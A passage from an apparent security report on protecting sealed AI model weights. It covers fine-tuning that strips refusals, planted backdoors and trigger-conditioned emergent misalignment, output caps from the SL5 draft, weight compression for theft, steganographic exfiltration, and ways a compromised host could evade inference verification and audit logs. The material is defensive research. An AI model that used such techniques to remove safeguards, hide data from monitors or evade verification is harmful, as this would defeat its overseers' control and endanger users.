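An enclave can therefore hold one base model and many adapters, and apply the right adapter when a customer's request arrives. Removing the adapter restores the original base model.

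Full fine-tuning can be just as reversible if the owner keeps the original weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's service trains the full weights, but the result gets its own identifier and the base model stays available. Other customers are at risk only if the new weights replace the old ones or if their requests are sent to the new model.

### Why a key is a poor guide here

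Signing with a key doesn't change it, so DigiNotar's keys stayed intact even though it lost control over how they were used. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's weights or adds an adapter that changes its behavior. The owner can therefore lose the model's integrity as well as control over its use, even though the weights stay secret.

This kind of damage also lasts longer. An intruder can't make any more signatures once he loses access to a signing service, but a model he has altered keeps giving altered answers to everyone it serves, even after he is disconnected.

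Attestation reveals the change only if the fingerprint covers the weights and any adapter as well as the code.

### Removing refusals

An intruder might first want a model that no longer refuses his requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that this took little training on a commercial model of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They then gave it 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

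| Model | Before | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples cost less than $0.20. Microsoft warns customers in its guide that 10 examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses, and recommends hundreds or thousands. That advice can be right for teaching a model a new skill even if 10 examples are enough to get it to use knowledge it already has, which is easier. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had made only fairly superficial changes to these models.

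Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. So if a model becomes less safe after fine-tuning, its owner can't assume that someone attacked it.

These results are out of date, because OpenAI has since retired the model and added checks. In 2023, OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples, while GPT-4 gave every one the highest harmfulness score, so better screening was possible. Screening still has limits. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) covers eight attacks that basic screening of the training data did not catch.

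Providers can also make the training safer. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of refusals into the 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful responses fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Newer methods prepare the model beforehand so that harmful training has less effect. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that some of these methods failed after as few as five passes through the training data, while its own still worked after 50.

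How much fine-tuning helps an intruder depends on which safeguards he faces. Fine-tuning can remove trained refusals, but any classifiers inside the enclave still check the altered model's answers. If he already has the login of a client with reduced safeguards, he has less to remove.

### Specialising the model

An intruder could also fine-tune the model for his own work, for example on the source code of a company he plans to attack. Microsoft reports that one legitimate customer, the legal technology company DraftWise, got a 30% improvement by fine-tuning a model on its own legal data. That figure comes from marketing material and is weak evidence of what an attacker would gain.

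An attacker may gain less from fine-tuning the model on source code than from removing its refusals. He can often put the code in the prompt instead, as OpenAI now expects most customers to do. He also can't take the specialised model with him. An adapter might be small enough to smuggle out, but it works only with the base weights, which stay sealed.

### Changing what other users receive

Most seriously, the intruder could change the answers other people get. He might want the model to give a bank's programmers code with security holes he can exploit later. Fine-tuning can teach a model to write such code, but in early experiments it had an obvious side effect.

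In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, such as by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports it in roughly 20% of responses from GPT-4o and about 50% from the newer GPT-4.1. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Apparently, the model had to learn to give insecure code to users who hadn't asked for it, not just learn to write it.

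Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and found that it also occurs with training data other than code (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o caused misbehaviour, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced misbehaviour. The narrow training had apparently strengthened a character that the model could already play.

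A saboteur would not want this side effect, because a model that praises Nazis soon attracts attention. But later work shows that the owner cannot rely on it as a warning sign.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. Insecure code made up anywhere from a small share to 90% of the data. Across these mixes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions at most 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to format each answer as Python code, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

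The trigger can be almost anything that resembles the bad examples. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o answered ordinary questions well. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip.

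A saboteur can also choose the trigger, which is called planting a backdoor. To measure how many bad examples this takes, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. This was true even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

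They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a given number of bad examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests and did about as well on ordinary tests.

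An intruder on the host could plant a backdoor by slipping a few poisoned examples into a dataset that a real client is uploading. A large dataset would not dilute them enough to protect the client, and it would make them harder to find. But Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors on fairly small models, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. They did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the safety training that commercial models get later.

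Sabotage also requires that other people use the altered model. An intruder who fine-tunes with one client's login normally gets a separate model under a new identifier, which can harm others only if they share that client's model, as a bank's programmers might. An intruder on the host may be able to send every client's requests to the altered model.

### Which defences hold

Most available defences are ordinary access controls. Whether they work on a compromised host depends mainly on whether the enclave or the host enforces them.

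| Defence | Against a compromised host | Against a compromised client |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only weights | Holds if the enclave checks what it loads | Holds |
| Separate right to train | Holds if the enclave checks it | Holds unless that client may train |
| Signed data and jobs | Holds against changed or invented jobs | Fails |
| Isolated adapters | Holds if the enclave matches adapters to clients | Protects other clients only |
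| Evaluation before release | Holds only if the host can't fake a pass | Catches some attacks |
| Restoring a known version | Holds if the enclave knows the current version | Holds |

When the weights are read-only, the code that serves customers has no command to change the model, so an intruder with a client's login can't alter it. The owner does any training on separate machines. Before loading the weights, the enclave computes their digest and compares it with one the owner has signed, so an intruder on the host can't substitute other weights. The enclave must check adapters too, because if it accepts any adapter from the host, an intruder there can still change how the model behaves. Customers can't fine-tune on machines set up this way, though OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning suggests that many would not miss it.

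An owner who offers fine-tuning can grant the right to train a model separately from the right to query it. Microsoft similarly separates training from deployment in its Foundry service, where ordinary users may train models but only users with the Owner role may deploy them. Administrators can override this by creating a role that allows both.

If the host decides who may train, an intruder there can grant himself permission. In a sealed system, the enclave would instead refuse any job not signed with a training key kept off the host. A stolen ordinary login would then be useless for fine-tuning. Training jobs are much rarer than ordinary requests and take minutes to hours, so a person could approve each one. The owner could also require approval from two people, like the quorum that protects some signing keys.

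The approval has to cover a particular job. Otherwise, an intruder on the host could wait for a genuine approval and attach his own data to it. The client could sign a job description that names the base model, the digest of the dataset, the number of passes through the data and who may use the result. If the enclave checks all of this and accepts each job only once, the host can't alter the data, invent a job or repeat an old one. Microsoft's automatic checks on uploaded files cover only format, text encoding and size, so they don't protect against tampering. Signatures don't help if the client is compromised, because the intruder can sign whatever he likes, or if somebody planted bad examples before the client signed the file.

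Isolated adapters limit the damage from such a job because the enclave applies each adapter only to requests from the client that owns it. A thief with one client's login can remove refusals for himself but can't change other clients' answers. As with exemptions from filters, the enclave can't rely on the host to identify the client behind each request, because an intruder on the host could then send the bank's requests through his own adapter.

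### Testing the result

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as hate, violence and illicit advice, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. None of the categories deals specifically with insecure code. If the host runs tests like these, an intruder can test a clean model and release an altered one. To prevent this, the enclave should accept only a signed result that identifies the exact weights tested.

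Even a test run in good faith can miss a backdoor. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of their test instructions, not far above the original model's 1.8%. When they added a secret phrase to the instructions, the rate rose to 63.3%.

Egler and colleagues tried a more thorough approach, giving an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, and asking it to rate how risky the fine-tuning job was. The agent audited eight malicious models and five harmless ones, 20 times each. With all its tools, it had a detection rate of 56.2% at a false alarm rate of 1%, which is just one of the 100 audits of harmless models. With no false alarms allowed, the detection rate dropped to 6.2%. Combining ten audits gave a detection rate of 49.4% with no false alarms, even though those agents had fewer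 tools.

False alarms matter most to a large public service. If 10 fine-tuning jobs in 10,000 were malicious, a detector with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch five or six of them and raise about 100 false alarms. The owner of a closely held sealed model may run only a few jobs a week and could investigate every alarm.

Some newer methods examine the weights instead of the model's answers, so they don't depend on guessing the right prompt. In a sealed system they would have to run inside the enclave. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, first fine-tuned copies of a model purely on complying with harmful requests, on refusing them, or on ordinary tasks. They averaged the changes in the weights to get a typical harmful change, μ_C, and a typical harmless one, μ_N. They then approximate any new change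 as a mixture, γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N, and score it by

s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N).

A score near 1 means the change looks like training on harmful compliance. Across 760 fine-tuned models, the scores rose almost perfectly in step with the share of harmful training data. They also separated pairs of models trained on identical prompts and differing only in whether the training answers complied or refused. The method therefore detects what the training taught, not just which subjects it covered.

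Across four kinds of test, the method had a 91% to nearly 100% chance of scoring a random harmful model above a random harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier method, *CANARY* (2026), which compares the model's internal activity before and after training, had a 66% to 73% chance in the same tests. But most of these experiments used models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and the score is designed to detect one kind of training. A model trained to write insecure code for the bank might look quite different.

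Measuring how far the weights have moved is less specific. In *SilentCall* (2026), fine-tuned models with a hidden backdoor did as well on standard tests as clean ones, but by one measure their weights had moved 2.20 and 1.46 times as far. The clean models had trained on the same data without the poisoned half, so only someone who already knows which half is poisoned could make this comparison. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) avoids this problem by using harmless updates to establish what normal changes look like, then comparing each new version with a trusted earlier one.

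### Going back to a known version

An owner who discovers a bad change can retrain the model or reload the old one. Wang and colleagues found that retraining on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misbehaviour on their tests. But Dubiński and colleagues later gave altered models up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, and the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original insecure code. A provider may also be unable to tell which examples caused the damage or how they altered the model, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026) points out.

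Reloading the old weights avoids both problems, because the owner can check those weights against their digest. The weights have to date from before the bad fine-tuning job. OpenAI saves versions of the model from the last three passes through a customer's data, but if the data was poisoned, all three have trained on it.

Restoring the earlier model works against an attacker who has compromised only a client, because he can't prevent it. An attacker who has compromised the host may save the altered model and start it again later. If someone approved that model before the problem was discovered, its signature is valid, so the enclave also needs a current version number that the host can't roll back.

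Restoring the original weights reverses a bad change but can't recover a stolen model, so a bad change is in one respect less serious than a theft. But restoring the weights doesn't fix the answers the altered model has already given. If it wrote insecure code for the bank for six weeks, somebody has to find and check that code. The owner can tell which code is affected only if the enclave recorded which version answered each request and kept that record somewhere the host could not edit it.

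## Capping what leaves the sealed area: the SL5 draft standard and inference verification

Controls on fine-tuning stop an intruder from changing a sealed model, but he can still steal its output. Two other defences act on that output. An output cap is a hardware limit on how many bytes can leave the sealed area each second, set low enough that copying terabytes of weights would take months or years. Inference verification recomputes some of the model's answers to check that nobody has hidden pieces of the weights in them. Both protect the weights from theft but do far less to stop an intruder who wants the answers.

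### The SL5 draft

SL5, the strictest of RAND's five security levels, describes a system that could plausibly hold off the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking organisations. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It published the first draft of its standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force updated the web edition on 4 June, but *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still labels it version 0.1.

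The draft's main use case is an AI company that has almost automated its own research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that, at that stage, a model's economic value comes more from research inside the company than from serving customers. The network in the draft therefore has no outside connections and no public-facing parts.

This network contains the "Weight Enclaves". A Weight Enclave is a separate network in a single building, not a protected area of a chip's memory as the name might suggest. It contains every machine that needs direct access to the weights, whether for training, inference, fine-tuning or studying the model's internals. Its AI chips must also hide their memory from their own hosts, much as enclaves in commercial hardware do. An intruder could therefore be on a host inside the Weight Enclave or on a machine in the wider network, and the cap limits what can pass from the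 enclave to the wider network.

Only tested and signed code may run in a Weight Enclave, and nobody may program there interactively. Research experiments written by a model run on a confined machine in the wider network, where the rules are looser.

The draft also requires two people to approve certain privileged operations. Each company draws up its own list, focusing on operations that involve the weights or the keys protecting them. For operations on the weights, at least one approver must be a custodian with the highest of five staff clearances. This could stop an intruder from exporting the weights, or from starting a fine-tuning job if the company lists that operation. But the rule does not apply to individual queries, so it would not stop an intruder who only sends prompts.

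### Permitted operations that add up to a leak

Thiergart and colleagues warn that signing every program is not enough. An AI chip runs a model as a long series of small operations, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or moving a block from one part of memory to another. A compromised host that controls the order of these operations may be able to combine permitted ones in a way that leaks data. For example, it might use one validly signed operation to move a block of weights to the place where the next operation reads answers, and then run that next operation, also validly signed, which encrypts answers and sends them to a client.

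The draft suggests two ways to prevent this. The chip's firmware could refuse any series of operations that does not follow an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, the company could merge the small operations into a few large programs and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in combination. Commercial chips do not yet have such protection, and the draft lists the feasibility of both approaches as an open question.

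The output cap is a backup in case all of this fails, since no weights reach the boundary while the seal holds. If malicious code gets at the weights, the cap limits how fast they can leave, even if nobody notices the theft. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft also calls for radio shielding around the racks, partly because an advanced model might be able to send data through its hardware's electromagnetic emissions, which a limit on network traffic would not block.

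Thiergart and colleagues do not specify how low the cap should be. They say it assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and that a company needs other controls where this is false.

They also suggest ways to keep the outputs small. The machines inside can combine results before sending them, or send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and leave the details to a weaker model in the wider network. The machines can also strip out the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This saves a lot of bandwidth, and it keeps the reasoning from anyone trying to distill the model if the code on the chip does the stripping rather than the host.

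### How much text fits under the cap

Suppose the owner wants copying a model of S bytes to take at least time T. The cap is then

C = S/T.

If each token of text takes up b bytes, the number of tokens that can leave in the same time is

N = CT/b = S/b.

Because T cancels out, an intruder can take out text equal in size to the whole model in the time it would take to steal the weights, however slow the owner makes the theft.

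For a 1-terabyte model and a one-year period, the cap is about 32 kilobytes a second. At 4 bytes per token, that allows 250 billion tokens a year, or about 7,900 a second. A host that produces 10,000 tokens a second would lose only about a fifth of its output to this cap.

DeepSeek's estimated 6.4 billion tokens of supervised data for R1 would be 25.6 gigabytes, or 2.6% of the model's size, so they would leave in 2.6% of the year, a little over nine days. The estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens from the 2026 distillation campaigns would take 7 to 19 months. If the owner lowered the cap so that stealing the weights took ten years, the R1-sized dataset would still get out in about three months.

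Some valuable outputs are much smaller. A 100-kilobyte exploit crosses the boundary in about three seconds. An intruder who uses the sealed model to grade his own model's work needs even less outgoing bandwidth, because the long texts travel inwards and only the verdicts come out. Suppose he submits two trillion tokens of attempts, each 8,000 tokens long, and gets back a one-token verdict on each. The 250 million verdicts come to a gigabyte, which can leave under the cap in about nine hours. The hardware would need months to read the attempts, so the model's speed would limit him long before the cap did.

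The cap is more effective against an intruder who collects logits. A full set is 200 kilobytes, so one can leave about every six seconds. Recovering a model's last layer takes about 5,100 sets, which would take nine hours to send out instead of half a second. Choosing each token inside the sealed area is still the better protection.

Honest traffic can also slow an intruder. If other clients use 80% of the cap, only 20% is left for answers to the intruder's own prompts, and the R1-sized dataset takes 47 days instead of nine. An owner who sets the cap only slightly above normal traffic might notice the extraction when honest requests begin to queue. But the intruder can also copy the other clients' answers unless end-to-end encryption hides them.

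### Compressing the weights and the text

These figures assume that a thief has to copy all S bytes, but he may need fewer because weights can lose much of their precision and still be useful. Companies serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size, but they need the compressed version to run efficiently. A thief may be able to compress the weights further because he can accept a version that is slow to unpack and needs repair.

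In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far an attacker could compress a model's weights. They split each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical groups. They then compressed the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. After unpacking the weights, they trained the model further to repair the damage from compression.

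Brown and colleagues ran their main test on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed the weights from 16 bits each to an average of 1.15, which they call 16-fold compression, though it is closer to 14-fold. They then trained the compressed model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6%, no better than guessing, so the model's knowledge had survived in the compressed weights.

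The evidence for larger models is mixed. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 11-fold compression, but it had only a twentieth as much repair training. For Llama-3-70B, the researchers suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible. They base this on how closely the unpacked weights matched the originals, not on full tests of the model, so the figure is best treated as a warning of how wrong the usual assumption could be.

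If the owner ignores compression, a cap meant to last a year lasts 23 days against a thief who compresses 16-fold, and just over two days against one who compresses 160-fold. The owner can restore the year by dividing the cap by the compression factor, c, but this also reduces the text that can leave from S/b to S/(cb).

| What must take a year to copy | Cap | Tokens out in a year | Time for 6.4 billion tokens |
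|---|---|---|---|
| The full 1 TB | 32 kB/s | 250 billion | 9 days |
| A copy compressed 16-fold | 2 kB/s | 16 billion | 150 days |
| A copy compressed 160-fold | 0.2 kB/s | 1.6 billion | 4.1 years |

A cap as tight as the last one would hinder someone who harvests text, but it would limit all users together to about 50 tokens a second. An attacker could still send out a 100-kilobyte exploit in under nine minutes.

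Text can be compressed too. A number that identifies one of 100,000 tokens takes 17 bits, about half the space of four letters. If the sealed hardware sent these numbers instead of letters, 470 billion tokens could leave in the year under the original cap, and the R1-sized dataset could leave in five days. A compressor that predicts each token from the ones before it can shrink the text further, because predictable tokens need very few bits. If it reduced the average to half a byte per token, the dataset could leave in 28 hours.

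An intruder on a host inside the Weight Enclave could compress what he had collected before it reached the boundary, but an intruder in the wider network could not, because he gets the text only after it has crossed.

The owner can also compress the model's outputs and limit uploads to what customers need, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed in 2024, according to Brown and colleagues. If the owner compresses all text eightfold and cuts the cap to an eighth, honest users get as many tokens as before, but copying the full weights takes eight years instead of one. Someone harvesting answers also gets as many tokens as before, so this helps only against theft of the weights.

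### Checking answers by recomputing them

A busy service needs a high cap on outgoing data, which may leave room for an attacker to get the weights out. If he has malicious code inside the sealed area, he can hide the weights in ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. For instance, the code might choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, while an accomplice posing as a customer records the bits.

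*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting weight exfiltration. A model chooses each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore repeat the calculation and should get the same answer.

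In this scheme, the server that passes messages to and from customers logs each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, isolated server picks some of these at random and recomputes the answers with a trusted copy of the model. If malicious code wrote "large" where the seed should have produced "big", the recomputed token won't match the logged one.

Checking an answer takes less hardware time than generating it. A model has to generate one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole answer and can calculate the probabilities at every position in a single pass. Generation typically uses the hardware three to five times less efficiently than checking does. The owner also doesn't have to check every message. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

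But honest runs do not always match either. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order can depend on how many requests the machine is handling. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and compared the answers token by token. At about 95% of the points they compared, every answer that had matched so far continued with the same token, and at the rest the answers split. A thief could hide data at the points where answers split, because a mismatch there looks like the effect of rounding.

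The verifier therefore scores how plausible each mismatch is. In the experiments, the software added a random number from the seed to each token's score and chose the token with the highest total. Suppose the verifier calculates totals of 5.31 for "big", 5.30 for "large" and 2.10 for "purple". A small rounding difference could have put "large" ahead, but not "purple". The verifier estimates the probability that rounding would have made the logged token win, and flags the token if that probability is below a threshold.

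This score gave the worst possible rating to about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens from the largest model tested. The researchers added a second test, based on how highly the model ranked the token before the random numbers were applied. In their main results, a token that fails the first test is classed as suspicious if it was among the model's top eight, and dangerous if it ranked lower.

The scheme limits how much a thief can send without anyone having to guess his method. If the verifier would accept k different tokens at some position, his choice among them can carry at most log₂ k bits, which is one bit for two tokens and nothing if only one is acceptable. The sum of these limits over a whole answer is the most that any hidden code could carry.

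### What the 200-fold slowdown means

Rinberg and colleagues tested four models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they cut the information a thief could hide in the answers to under 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, which slows theft more than 200-fold. In their example, a service sends out a terabyte a day, so stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

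That comparison assumes a thief who can fill entire answers with stolen data, which simpler filters might catch. Identifying one token in the vocabulary takes about 16 bits, so 0.5% is 0.08 bits per token, or about one hidden bit in every 12 tokens. Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief can hide up to five bits per word in natural-looking text. Against a thief who already hides data that way, the improvement is closer to 40-fold.

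Compressing the weights also cancels part of the gain. A thief who first shrinks the model 16-fold needs less than two weeks instead of 200 days. However, 0.5% is an upper limit, and a real code would probably carry less. The researchers also expect much tighter limits if the accomplice doesn't know the seed, though proving this requires further assumptions.

The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. For a host that produces 864 million tokens a day, the higher rate would mean about 8.6 million false flags a day and the lower one about 86,000. A security team couldn't check each flag at either rate, so it would have to count flags by customer or machine and investigate unusual totals.

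The results may also be worse on a real service under attack. All four models are small by commercial standards, and a thief could search for prompts that allow more acceptable tokens than ordinary conversations do. The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them.

A compromised host cannot be trusted to choose the seeds, keep the logs or pick which messages to verify. If the thief can choose the seeds, he can try many and keep those whose honest answers happen to encode his data. If he can edit the logs, he can replace a doctored answer with a clean one before the verifier sees it. If he knows which messages the verifier will pick, he can doctor only the others. The sealed hardware could generate each seed and sign the record itself, but a machine outside the host would have to confirm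 that the signed answer was the one sent.

Two other protections make verification harder. With end-to-end encryption, the verifier needs its own way to read prompts and answers. When the sealed hardware removes the model's reasoning, the verifier still needs that reasoning, because each token of the answer depends on it. The verifier therefore fits most naturally inside the area that the cap protects, where it can read everything and send out little more than a pass or a fail.

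### Why an honest answer passes

Suppose the seal is intact and the intruder controls only the host. He asks the model to find a flaw in a bank's software and write an exploit. The sealed hardware runs the approved code on the approved weights, with a properly generated seed. The verifier later repeats the calculation with the same prompt and seed and gets the same exploit, apart from a few tokens that rounding can explain. The answer passes verification, as would every other answer the intruder collected this way, even if they totaled billions of tokens.

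The verifier tests whether an answer follows from its prompt, not whether the sender was entitled to ask. In this case the answer does follow, so the scoring is correct and a stricter threshold would not help. Rinberg and colleagues make the same point about distillation, which they think needs "an entirely different set of defenses". Their suggestions include limits on how much each user can ask.

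Verification can still catch some of what an intruder does from the host. If he rewrites part of an answer on its way to a client, that part will not match the verifier's output, provided the log records what the client received. Verification should also expose many altered models, as long as the verifier uses the weights the owner approved. A related method by some of the same researchers could detect from 300 tokens whether a provider had switched to a less precise version of a model. An intruder who fine-tuned the model to write insecure code would probably change its answers at least as much, but an owner who checks only a sample of answers could miss a backdoor that is rarely triggered.

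The cap limits how much data can leave the sealed area, and verification limits how much of that data can be stolen weights instead of honest text. Only the cap limits how many of the model's answers an attacker can harvest, and it does so loosely, so neither measure stops an attacker from taking a single valuable answer.

### Internal research and public services

How well a cap works depends on how much legitimate text has to leave the sealed area, and a group of human researchers needs little. Someone reading 250 words a minute needs about 25 bytes a second, so 32 kilobytes a second is enough for nearly 1,300 people reading continuously.

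Automated research, the draft's main use case, needs more. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 200 bytes a second, so the same cap has room for about 160 agents, or ten if the owner has tightened it 16-fold. If nine tenths of what the agents write is reasoning, removing it makes room for ten times as many. A company that wants thousands of agents would still have to keep most of their communication inside the Weight Enclave, or let weaker models outside do the detailed work, as the draft proposes.

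A public service is in a much worse position because its purpose is to send text out. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages, or 30 kilobytes, a day. A cap high enough for that total of 3 terabytes a day would also let a thief send out a 1-terabyte model in eight hours. Splitting the service among many machines, each with its own low cap, doesn't help if the thief controls them all. With 1,000 machines capped at 32 kilobytes a second, he could take a different thousandth of the weights from each and have the whole model in under nine hours.

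In practice a thief would have to hide the data and collect it through customer accounts, which slows him down. Brown and colleagues calculate the time as the size of the compressed model divided by E × N × s, where E is the output each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can hide data. They assume up to 200,000 accounts, a share of one tenth and a model of 1.8 trillion weights, which takes up 3.6 terabytes. Their formula gives these times:

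| What each user receives per day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The 32-fold compression is optimistic for the thief, since Qwen2-1.5B had already dropped to 48.4% on MMLU at about 28-fold. The type of output matters more than the compression, so Brown and colleagues suggest letting only text out of the machines that hold the language model and turning it into speech elsewhere. Compression still greatly improves the thief's odds when only text gets out. If the owner has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day, the thief has a 0.25% chance of getting the full weights out unnoticed, but an 83% chance with the compressed ones.

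Caps can still be worthwhile for a public service. Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic to protect its weights, according to Rinberg and colleagues. But as legitimate traffic grows relative to the model's size, the draft's assumption stops being true, and protection has to come from verification and control over who gets an account.

Internal use also keeps text that leaves a Weight Enclave on a network with no outside connections. An intruder who has harvested the text from a host there needs a second way out, such as a bribed employee with a storage device. The cap alone protects only the weights, but this isolation protects the model's answers too. A public service can't be isolated this way because its answers have to reach customers over the internet.

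## Authorising and counting each request inside the seal

Output caps and verification apply to every request in the same way, regardless of who sent it. To stop an intruder on the host from submitting their own prompts, the sealed hardware must identify which client sent each request and track how much that client has already used, without relying on the host for either.

### A request the host cannot forge

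Take the programmer at the bank again. Before she sends anything, the model's owner signs a permission for her on a machine the host can't reach. The permission names her public key, the purposes she may use the model for, the number of tokens she may use, and an end date. The request then goes through five steps:

1. Her computer checks the enclave's attestation, as with any end-to-end encryption.
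2. It writes a request containing the prompt, a purpose such as code review, a budget of 20,000 tokens, a serial number one higher than her last, the identity of the enclave, and a new public key for the reply.
3. It signs all of this with her private key and encrypts it so that only the enclave can read it.
4. The enclave checks the signature, the permission, the purpose and the serial number. If she has 20,000 tokens left, it sets them aside.
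5. The enclave runs the model, encrypts the answer with the reply key, and returns any unused tokens to her balance.

The signature shows who sent the request, which encryption alone doesn't. The serial number stops an intruder from submitting a user's request twice, and the enclave's identity stops him from submitting it to another machine that hasn't seen that number. The budget has to cover input tokens as well as output tokens, or it would hardly limit someone who uses the model as a grader.

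The stated purpose is the weakest of these checks, because a client can label a request for an exploit "code review" and the signature will still be valid. The enclave can still use the purpose to decide which commands to allow, for instance by refusing fine-tuning to anyone with permission only for code review.

The closest working example, *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), runs a small image-recognition model on a microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of memory, the kind of chip that controls sensors and appliances. The model's provider signs a limit on how many times a client may run the model. The client numbers and signs each request, and a protected part of the chip checks the signatures and keeps the count. The limit is meant to stop an attacker from copying the model by querying it many times, even if they control both the device and the client.

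The protection added 0.07% to the average run time, which rose from 1,160.93 to 1,161.76 milliseconds. The chip rejected a replayed request, a request over the limit and a request with a false model identifier. But Kiri and colleagues ran only one test for each attack, on a model of 76 kilobytes, so their results are better evidence that the logic works than of how much time it would add in a data centre.

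A language model would need a different count, because a request can use ten tokens or a hundred thousand, while runs of an image classifier are much alike. VECODI also returns its results unencrypted, so an intruder on the device can read them. In the published algorithm, the provider's permission has no serial number, so an intruder who kept an old permission could apparently present it again after the provider lowered the limit.

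### A count that cannot go backwards

The enclave must keep a count of each client's usage across restarts, which erase its memory. It can save the count on the host's disk, encrypted and signed so that the intruder can't read it or alter it undetected. But the intruder can keep an old copy of the file, restart the enclave and supply that copy, which still has a valid signature.

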